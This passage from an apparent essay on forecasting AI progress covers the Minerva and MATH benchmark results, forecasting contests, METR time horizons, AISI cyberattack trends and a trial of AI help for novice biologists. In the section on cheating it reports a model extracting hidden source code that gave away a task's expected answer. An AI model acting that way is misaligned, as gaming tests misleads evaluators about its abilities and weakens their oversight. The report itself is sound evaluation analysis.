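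### How Minerva passed 50%

Fifteen months later, *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022) reported a score of 50.3% for Minerva, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. Minerva was a version of PaLM, Google's general language model, trained further on web pages and scientific papers that contained mathematics. It had no calculator or other external tools.

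| Parameters | PaLM | Minerva, one answer | Minerva, most common of many answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1.5% | 14.1% | 25.4% |
| 62 billion | 4.4% | 27.6% | 43.4% |
| 540 billion | 8.8% | 33.6% | 50.3% |

Extending the GPT-2 trend line to 540 billion parameters gives a score of about 10%, and PaLM, which is that size, scored 8.8%. The comparison is loose, because the GPT-2 models had received extra training in mathematics and PaLM had not. Still, making a general model larger had helped about as little as Hendrycks and colleagues expected. They did not foresee how soon changes in method would make their trend irrelevant.

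Specialised data made the biggest difference, adding about 25 points to the largest model's score. The extra training used 26 billion tokens and about 3% of PaLM's original compute. With this training, even the 8-billion-parameter Minerva beat the largest PaLM. Hendrycks and colleagues had already found that training on their own collection of exercises let a model with 0.1 billion parameters match one 130 times its size.

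Majority voting added another 17 points. The largest Minerva model generated 64 solutions to each problem, and the researchers took the most common final answer. This works because there are more ways to get a problem wrong than to get it right. Suppose a model reaches the right answer in 30% of its attempts and divides the rest evenly among ten wrong ones. In 64 attempts, the right answer should appear about 19 times and each wrong one four or five times, so the most common answer is right even though most attempts are wrong. The method takes 64 times as much computation for each question.

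The contribution of written-out reasoning is harder to isolate. Lewkowycz and colleagues used a fixed prompt with four worked solutions, so PaLM's 8.8% probably includes its effect. But when Hendrycks and colleagues had GPT-2 write out a solution before answering, its accuracy fell from 6.9% to 5.3%. They suspected that an early mistake led to errors in the rest of the solution, and expected the method to help once models made fewer mistakes. The benefit of written-out reasoning therefore depended partly on better models, which scale had helped to produce.

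Increasing model size also raised scores much more after the specialised training. From the smallest Minerva to the largest, the score for a single answer rose by about 11 points per tenfold increase in parameters, compared with 1.3 points in the GPT-2 results. This was despite the largest Minerva having received much less of the extra training. The forecast of 10³⁵ parameters failed because it assumed that the rate of improvement with size depended only on the task, when it also depended on the data.

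### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021, Steinhardt, one of the creators of MATH, had paid for forecasts of the best score that any system would reach on MATH and three other benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. The forecasting platform Hypermind recruited the participants, and each question carried a $5,000 prize pool.

*AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) compared the first set of forecasts with the results. Forecasters predicted a score of 12.7% on MATH, and Minerva reached 50.3%. They predicted 57.1% on MMLU, and the result was about 68%. Both results were far out in the tails of their probability distributions. Capability on a video benchmark also improved somewhat faster than they expected, but robustness, measured by how well systems recognised images altered to fool them, improved more slowly.

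The two big misses had different causes. Minerva's score came from the changes described above. Chinchilla's MMLU score alone nearly matched the contest's outcome, so Chinchilla's better division of compute between model size and data probably explains much of the MMLU miss.

Google published Minerva's result on the day the forecasts came due, and the MATH forecast would have looked much better if Google had published a day later. But the forecasters had predicted a score of only a little over 50% for 2025, and Minerva reached that level three years early. Steinhardt had thought the 2025 forecast surprisingly high at the time.

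The contest's software may have made the forecasts worse by limiting how wide a range forecasters could enter. Eli Lifland, a participant, thought there was a 40% chance that a wider range would have covered the MMLU result, but doubted that it would have helped with MATH. Steinhardt had also paid the forecasting group Samotsvety about $2,500 for a separate forecast with no such limit. The group had given only about a one-in-four chance that the best MATH score would be above 50.3% by 2026.

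One reader of the results suggested that forecasters would have done better to start from how quickly earlier benchmarks had improved after publication. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year. A forecaster who looked at such cases would have had good reason to consider a score of 50% on MATH possible, though not necessarily to predict it.

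Steinhardt then made his own forecasts for June 2023, and did better. According to his follow-up, *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), both outcomes fell near the middle of his distributions, and the crowd on Metaculus, another forecasting platform, did slightly better than he did. Hypermind's forecasters again badly underestimated the MMLU result. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) concludes that machine learning researchers had improved their calibration by the second year. This is hard to verify, because Steinhardt's evidence about most researchers in the first year came from informal conversations. He thought the experts who later registered forecasts might have been better informed than most researchers, or might have tried harder because they had to give numbers.

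### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The same pattern appeared in a larger competition in 2022. *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* describes how 80 superforecasters (generalists with strong track records) and 89 experts in various fields spent four months predicting risks to humanity and shorter-term developments, and trying to persuade each other where they disagreed.

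By the time of the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The table gives the average probability each group had assigned to what happened in AI.

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
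| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts' advantage on MATH may be partly due to timing. In the first stage of the tournament, superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that the best score in 2024 would be above 55%, slightly above Minerva's result that summer. Steinhardt suggests that some experts may have heard about Minerva before they submitted their forecasts.

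The Olympiad result also settles the disagreement between Yudkowsky, who had given it at least a 16% chance, and Christiano, who had given it 8%. Neither had thought it likely, but Yudkowsky was closer. On this evidence alone, someone who started out undecided between them should now favour his judgement by only about two to one.

The same forecasters were too optimistic about some other technologies. They expected green hydrogen to be much cheaper in 2024 than it was, and machines to capture far more carbon dioxide from the air than they did. Across all the resolved questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and individuals in neither group did better than an algorithm that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events, which suit such algorithms. The MATH question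 fit neither description, and extending the benchmark's early trend would have given a very inaccurate forecast.

The institute also found no meaningful correlation between a participant's short-term accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk. Having been right about benchmarks is little extra reason to trust a participant's estimate of the risk of catastrophe.

### Benchmark results in 2025 and 2026

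More recent forecasts have been closer to what happened. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores a survey of 421 people, whom the AI Digest recruited mainly through social media and its newsletter. Half of them expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, so they were much more confident in AI progress than most earlier forecasters.

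| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |

The forecasters were almost exactly right about FrontierMath, too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified and too pessimistic about the other two benchmarks. Their FrontierMath forecast is less impressive than it looks, because OpenAI announced around the time of the survey that its o3 model had scored 24%. The organisers added o3's results to the reference figures several weeks after opening the survey. Forecasters who had seen that score were predicting a rise to 40% from 24%, rather than from 2%. Those who expected human-level machines by 2030 did no better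 on the benchmarks than those who expected them later.

Progress continued in 2026. *MathNet* (2026) introduced more than 30,000 Olympiad-level problems from 47 countries, on which Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 78.4% in April. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. In September 2026 the technology outlet QbitAI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6%. Epoch AI had by then corrected the set and cut it from 50 problems to 43, so the two scores are not strictly comparable, but faulty problems cannot explain most of the rise.

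Even people who follow the field closely were still forecasting too little progress. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) discusses its author's mid-January forecast of the length of software tasks that models could complete by the end of the year. By early March, that forecast already seemed clearly too conservative. A second prediction, that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year, also seemed to have failed, though the case was more ambiguous on a closer look.

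Results like these are hard to reconcile with an expectation that progress would soon stall. Marcus suggested in 2022 that deep learning was hitting a wall, but he attached no date or score to the claim, so it cannot be graded like the forecasts above. Anyone who used it to plan for AI's mathematical ability by 2026 would have been badly wrong. A high score on FrontierMath does not count against his later, narrower claim that more data and compute alone would not produce AGI. The doubts about scaling that NLP researchers expressed in the 2022 survey did not amount to a prediction that progress would stall.

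### Gains from outside the scaling laws

The largest gains since 2024 owe much to reinforcement learning and to computation spent while answering, neither of which the scaling laws of 2020 and 2022 described. In reinforcement learning, developers take a model that already predicts text, have it attempt problems whose answers software can check, and adjust its parameters to make the kinds of attempt that succeeded more likely. A model can also use more computation while answering by writing out long reasoning or making many attempts, as Minerva did, but the scaling laws have no term for how long the finished model works on a problem.

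OpenAI's o3 used both. According to Epoch AI's figures, it raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24% and the best SWE-bench Verified score from 55% to 71.7%. Each increase was more than half of the total rise on that benchmark by the end of 2025. Pretraining (the initial training on text) may still have contributed substantially, because o3 was built on a large pretrained model. But these increases, like Zhang and colleagues' results in mathematics, show that a forecast from pretraining compute alone could have been poor.

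Estimates of how much scale contributed are rough. Steinhardt tried to break down what he counted as an 18-point rise in the best MATH score between 2022 and 2023, when a version of GPT-4 with further training set the new record. He attributed about 6 points to a larger and better-trained model, 2 to more pretraining data, and 8 to better written-out reasoning, which the model probably learned from worked solutions. By his estimate, scale (the first two) accounts for a little under half of the gain, but he thought it accounted for most of the improvement on MMLU.

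The contest's rules also excluded some gains from new methods. A better way to choose among a model's answers added about 10 points on MATH, but it relied on training data the rules did not allow. By August 2023 a version of GPT-4 that could run code had reached 84.3%, but this did not count because the contest barred calculators.

The growth rates that Alexander used in his review of Cotra's forecast give a broader estimate. If effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year and better algorithms contributed a factor of three, more physical compute contributed the remaining factor of about 3.6, which is slightly over half of the growth in orders of magnitude. This estimate treats every algorithmic improvement as extra compute and does not separate pretraining from reinforcement learning, so it cannot show how much of the progress since 2024 came from the mechanism that Kaplan and Hoffmann measured.

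Sceptics can fairly say that scaling laws did not predict these results. The laws relate pretraining compute to loss, so a score that rises because developers have taught a model to reason at length is not evidence for them. If pretraining had been enough, companies would have had less reason to look for other methods. Hendrycks and colleagues were right that mathematics would need new methods, and their main mistake was to overestimate how hard those methods would be to find.

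But scale still mattered with the new methods. Voting added 11 points to the smallest Minerva's score and 17 to the largest one's, although the largest made only a quarter as many attempts. Reinforcement learning similarly needs a model that can already solve a problem some of the time, because otherwise there are no successful attempts to reinforce. Minerva was still a transformer predicting the next token, so developers did not have to abandon neural networks for the explicit symbolic rules that Marcus recommended.

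Forecasters can also argue that they did not need to know where improvement would come from. People had been finding better data, prompts and training methods throughout the period, and it was reasonable to expect them to find more. This is a good argument for extending trends in overall progress, and since 2021 those who expected fast gains on benchmarks have mostly been right. But the argument depends on the behaviour of researchers and companies, so the accuracy of such forecasts cannot be credited to the loss curves.

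## From task scores to dangerous capabilities

The third step assumes that a model that does well on a test can also cause serious harm outside it. Without that assumption, even an accurate forecast of a benchmark score does not predict danger. Evaluators have examined the assumption using measures closer to the harm itself, such as simulated cyberattacks and a trial in a biology laboratory.

### What a score leaves out

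A model's results depend heavily on the software around it. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the software problems in SWE-bench Verified when given a few simple tools. The best public system known to use the same model solved 62.2%. Such systems typically use separate prompts to locate the bug, write tests and try again, and they often let the model do more computation. None of this changes the model's parameters, so the score can nearly double while the loss stays the same.

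The amount of computation per task matters too. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models up to 100 million tokens each for simulated attacks on company networks. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), the models would probably have improved further with more tokens.

Further training can add abilities with little extra compute, as it did for Minerva in mathematics. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) puts the compute usually needed for such fine-tuning at less than 1% of that used in pretraining. A model can also change between tests. AISI first tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, then received a newer one, which completed a simulated attack that no model had completed before.

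Other obstacles make a model less capable in the world than its scores suggest. In a METR note on the limits of its time horizons (2026), models could handle software tasks 40 to 100 times longer than the tasks they could do by looking at a computer screen, partly because they perceive images poorly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could do only the equivalent of about two minutes of human work when making coffee in a real kitchen. A test score is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the harm a model could do.

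### Compute thresholds and the case against them

Some lawmakers chose training compute as the basis for regulation because they wanted a rule they could apply before anyone knew how to measure danger well. The EU's AI Act treats a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as a systemic risk unless its developer can show otherwise. Since August 2025, developers of such models have had extra duties, including testing them and reporting serious incidents. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) explains that these thresholds rely on scaling laws because they use compute as a proxy for capability and capability as a proxy for possible harm.

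The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that hard-coded compute thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" because the relation between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too fast. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes several ways a model can become more dangerous without exceeding a compute threshold. A developer can let the model reason for longer when it answers, fine-tune it, or train a small model on the outputs of a large one (distillation).

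Defenders reply that compute thresholds only serve to select which models to examine. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, accept that compute alone is not enough to regulate by and see capability tests as a supplement to it. Compute is easy to measure and correlates with capability. If models above the threshold are then tested, regulators can tolerate many false alarms, for the same reason that precautions that imposed little burden made sense to people who thought dangerous abilities were unpredictable.

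This is a good reply for the largest models, because an ability that first appears in the biggest training runs will appear above the threshold, where regulators are looking. It is less convincing for later models. Once a large model has a dangerous ability, another developer may be able to distil that ability into a smaller model below the threshold, which the filter could miss.

The number of models above a fixed compute threshold also grows. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that by the end of 2028, 165 models will have passed 10²⁵ operations and 81 will have passed 10²⁶, the threshold in a US export framework that the government abandoned in 2025. Regulators could raise the threshold to keep the number manageable, but a model that was worth testing at 10²⁵ operations would be no safer just because larger models exist.

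### From effective compute to loss

To account for better algorithms, Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, called for new tests of dangerous capabilities after a set increase in effective compute, which counts gains in efficiency as extra computation. A model trained with twice the operations, by a method that is twice as efficient, has four times the effective compute. Heim and Koessler consider effective compute a highly promising measure. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the new version centres on risk reports and safety roadmaps.

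To say that one method is twice as efficient as another, a developer has to compare their results, usually by loss. OpenAI has since proposed that developers compare their models' pretraining loss directly, as part of shared safety standards. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made the case for this and published the company's own measurements.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Over much of that period, METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete half the time, rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to 214 minutes for GPT-5. Mowshowitz attributes nearly all of OpenAI's progress in those years to post-training and reasoning. A regulator who ordered new tests only when loss fell would have had almost no reason to order any while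 models were learning to do hours of programming.

The flat stretch may be partly an artefact of measurement. OpenAI changed its token vocabulary between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which could hide some improvement if the company did not correct for it. It also measured loss on a small amount of text. But pretraining loss started to improve again with GPT-5.3 and had fallen a long way by GPT-6.2, so it is still useful for tracking pretraining.

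Yudkowsky responded to the graph by saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which values of the loss. He had made the same complaint in 2021. After five years and many more models, developers can identify the loss at which past abilities appeared, but they still have no accepted way to predict where the next one will appear.

### Forecasts for programming, hacking and research agents

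In early 2025, Pimpale and colleagues published forecasts of how well agents would do on three benchmarks that are more closely related to dangerous capabilities than exam questions are: SWE-bench Verified, Cybench (problems from cybersecurity contests) and RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks). Their main forecasts did not use loss.

Their method first fits a straight line from a model's release date to its Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose the better of two models' answers. It then fits an S-curve from that rating to the benchmark score. Release date reflects everything that improves over time, including algorithms and spending, and it is public even when a developer keeps a model's compute secret.

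One study compared six methods on 38 models, fitting each method to older models and using it to predict the scores of the best newer ones. The table gives the typical error in percentage points.

| Route to the benchmark score | Starting from training compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through the Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through a general capability factor | 10.5 | 8.2 |

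The compute figures also reflect estimated loss, because Pimpale and colleagues converted each model's compute into the smallest amount that would reach the same loss under DeepMind's 2022 equation. In effect, they compared estimated loss with release date as predictors, and release date did better in the two-stage methods. The test sets were small, and some covered only two months, so the exact ranking of the methods may not hold up.

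They then made two forecasts for January 2026, one for agents with simple tools and one for the best agents anyone had built. The outcomes below are the best results Epoch AI recorded for the end of 2025.

| Benchmark | Forecast, simple agent | Forecast, best agent | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 82% |

The programming forecast was about 6 points too high and the hacking forecast 16 points too low. Pimpale and colleagues expected the best agents to reach 90% on Cybench in December 2026. An S-curve through their two predictions reaches the actual result, 82%, in about July 2026, so that result came roughly half a year early. The hacking forecast may have been too low partly because few people had yet tried to build good agents for Cybench, so the forecasters had little evidence of how much better agents could do. They had also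 warned that progress might be faster than they forecast because they made no allowance for models that use more computation to reason.

On RE-Bench, where human experts score 1, they predicted a score of 0.73 for January 2026. Their 95% interval for when an agent would match the experts ran from August 2025 to May 2033, which is so wide that it gives little guidance on when AI might begin to speed up its own development.

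These forecasts are respectable, and better than most of the early ones for mathematics. But they were too low for the more dangerous of the two skills, and even a perfect prediction of the Cybench score would not show how well an agent would do against a company that was defending itself.

### METR's time horizons

METR's measure replaces the percentage with a length of time. The evaluators pay skilled people to do each task and record how long they take. They then run a model on the same tasks and fit a curve that relates its chance of success to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which that chance falls to one half. It does not measure how long the model works, which is usually several times less than the human time on tasks the model completes.

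A 50% time horizon also doesn't mean that the model succeeds half the time on every task of that length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In a January 2026 revision, METR increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and estimated a doubling time of 196 days for the whole period, but 89 days since 2024. AISI used METR's data to estimate a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024 for the length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time. A forecast depends heavily on which estimate it uses, since over two years a doubling time of seven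 months multiplies the horizon by about 11, one of 4.2 months by about 50, and one of 89 days by nearly 300.

Equal proportional increases in task length may not be equally hard to achieve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are nearly all equally difficult for AI. Extending a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Part of GPT-5's lead over GPT-4 came from gains in this easier range. For the same reason, if successive models keep doubling the horizon at the same rate beyond 30 minutes, they are improving faster than before.

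By 2026 the tasks were nearly too short to measure the best models. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February, and Claude Mythos Preview had one of at least 16 hours a few months later. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR calls any measurement above 16 hours unreliable. The estimates of how long tasks take people are also uncertain. In a March 2026 analysis of its modelling choices, METR estimated that correcting for this might lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but it could not rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%.

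Cheating is another problem. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it caught the model cheating more often than any public model it had run with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR (2026) reported that the horizon depended heavily on how evaluators treated such attempts. For a forecast of danger, the cheating may be more informative than the horizon, because breaking a test's rules to get at hidden files is a small version of what safety researchers worry about, however the attempt is scored.

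### Benchmark tasks and ordinary work

METR chose tasks that people can do without knowing a project's history and that software can grade. Most jobs aren't like that, and METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks and when people judge the whole result. In November 2026 it published a new version, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), with longer and more open-ended tasks. In one task, models had to design new AI tests for METR. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

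OpenAI's figures on its own staff's work support the same conclusion. In *Research acceleration* (2026), agents' estimated success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours it rose from 13% to 35%. By this measure, the agents' 50% horizon was still under four hours, months after METR had measured at least 16 hours for Mythos Preview. Success also varied with the kind of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing certain code for running finished models.

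Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from company data like these that benchmarks and the forecasts based on them greatly exaggerate what AI can do, and that the gap between measured and actual ability is growing. The size of the gap depends partly on how task length is defined. METR's contractors are new to the code, so they take longer than a company's own staff would, which lengthens the horizon. Whether the gap is growing is harder to judge, because the data cover only a few months, during which success at two-to-four-hour tasks doubled.

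Naam's point also applies unevenly to dangerous capabilities. Choosing a research direction takes judgement, and it may take months to learn whether the choice was right. But a program that breaks into a computer either works or doesn't, and a developer can train a model on that result, just as with a mathematics problem. Skill at cyberattacks may therefore follow the coding benchmarks more closely than skill at most office work does.

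### AISI's estimates for cyberattacks

AISI uses METR's approach to measure models' cybersecurity skills, with tasks that require a model to find and exploit a weakness in a target system. It reports each model's time horizon, the length of task the model completes 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 16 minutes under AISI's standard limit of 2.5 million tokens per task.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months. Leaving out any one model gave estimates between 4.1 and 5.0 months, which suggested that the new figure was fairly robust. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed substantially above both trends. AISI does not know whether their results are the start of a new, faster trend or a one-time departure from the old one.

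Even without those two models, the revision from eight months per doubling to 4.7 raises the horizon's yearly growth from 2.8-fold to almost sixfold. Someone who used the November figure to plan two years ahead would have prepared for attacks about a quarter as long as the February figure implies.

AISI also had too few long tasks to find the limits of what the models can do. Only six take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 completed five of them on every attempt. Without the token limit, models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. The limit keeps the results comparable over time, but they understate what an attacker using more tokens could do.

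For a more realistic test, AISI uses simulated attacks on small company networks. The newer version of Mythos Preview completed one attack, which has 32 steps, in 6 of 10 attempts, and a second attack in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 completed the first in 3 of 10. Completing these attacks is much closer to a dangerous capability than scoring well on exam questions, but the attacker starts inside the network and nobody is defending it. AISI says its trend is not a prediction, and that it does not show when AI will reach any particular threshold or how well AI would do against defended systems.

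### Novices in a laboratory

Biological weapons differ in that someone has to do the physical work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether language models help beginners with it. They randomly assigned 153 people, mostly undergraduates with very little laboratory experience, to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The models had no safety classifiers to block their answers. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt tasks that together resemble the process of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff assessing the results did not know who had used AI.

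| Outcome | With language models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence of three tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference is statistically significant. People with language models did reach more of the intermediate stages, and their completion rates were higher at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI makes success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

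The models used in the trial had done well on biology benchmarks, and leading models beat experts on some of them. Hong and colleagues suggest that these tests overstate the help a beginner gets, because experts write the questions. A beginner may not know what to ask, and may not notice when an answer is wrong. In the cloning task, for instance, participants with AI placed their first orders sooner but got them right no more often, because the models often supplied incorrect genetic sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Participants who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at cell culture.

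In a companion study to the trial, experts and superforecasters had predicted that 27% of people with language models would complete the core sequence, compared with 12% of those without. The 27% forecast was far too high. Forecasters had for years mostly underestimated AI on mathematics benchmarks, but here they overestimated how much it would help people in the physical world.

But the trial does not refute their view of how much AI helps. They expected AI to make completion 2.25 times as likely, which is within the trial's confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The interval is wide because there were only nine successes in total. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It is good evidence against a very large effect on beginners in mid-2025, but weak evidence against a moderate one.

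The study could make a real attempt look either easier or harder than it would be. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and some of the cloning work was simplified, so a real attempt would be harder. But they had only four hours of training in using AI, and none of the specialised tools that a determined group might build. The models were also more than a year old by late 2026. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

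AISI's own laboratory research is more worrying. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus as those with only the internet. The two findings are compatible if AI helps much more with planning an experiment than with carrying it out. But AISI also says that novices have succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with AI's help, so a lack of physical skill may not remain an obstacle for long.

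A trial with newer models would be better evidence than any benchmark score, and far better than a loss curve, but it would be slow. Hong and colleagues finished their sessions in August 2025 and published in February 2026, while AISI's February estimate for cyberattacks was out of date by May. A developer deciding whether to release a model may have to choose between a benchmark result from that week and a measurement of real harm from a model it has already replaced.
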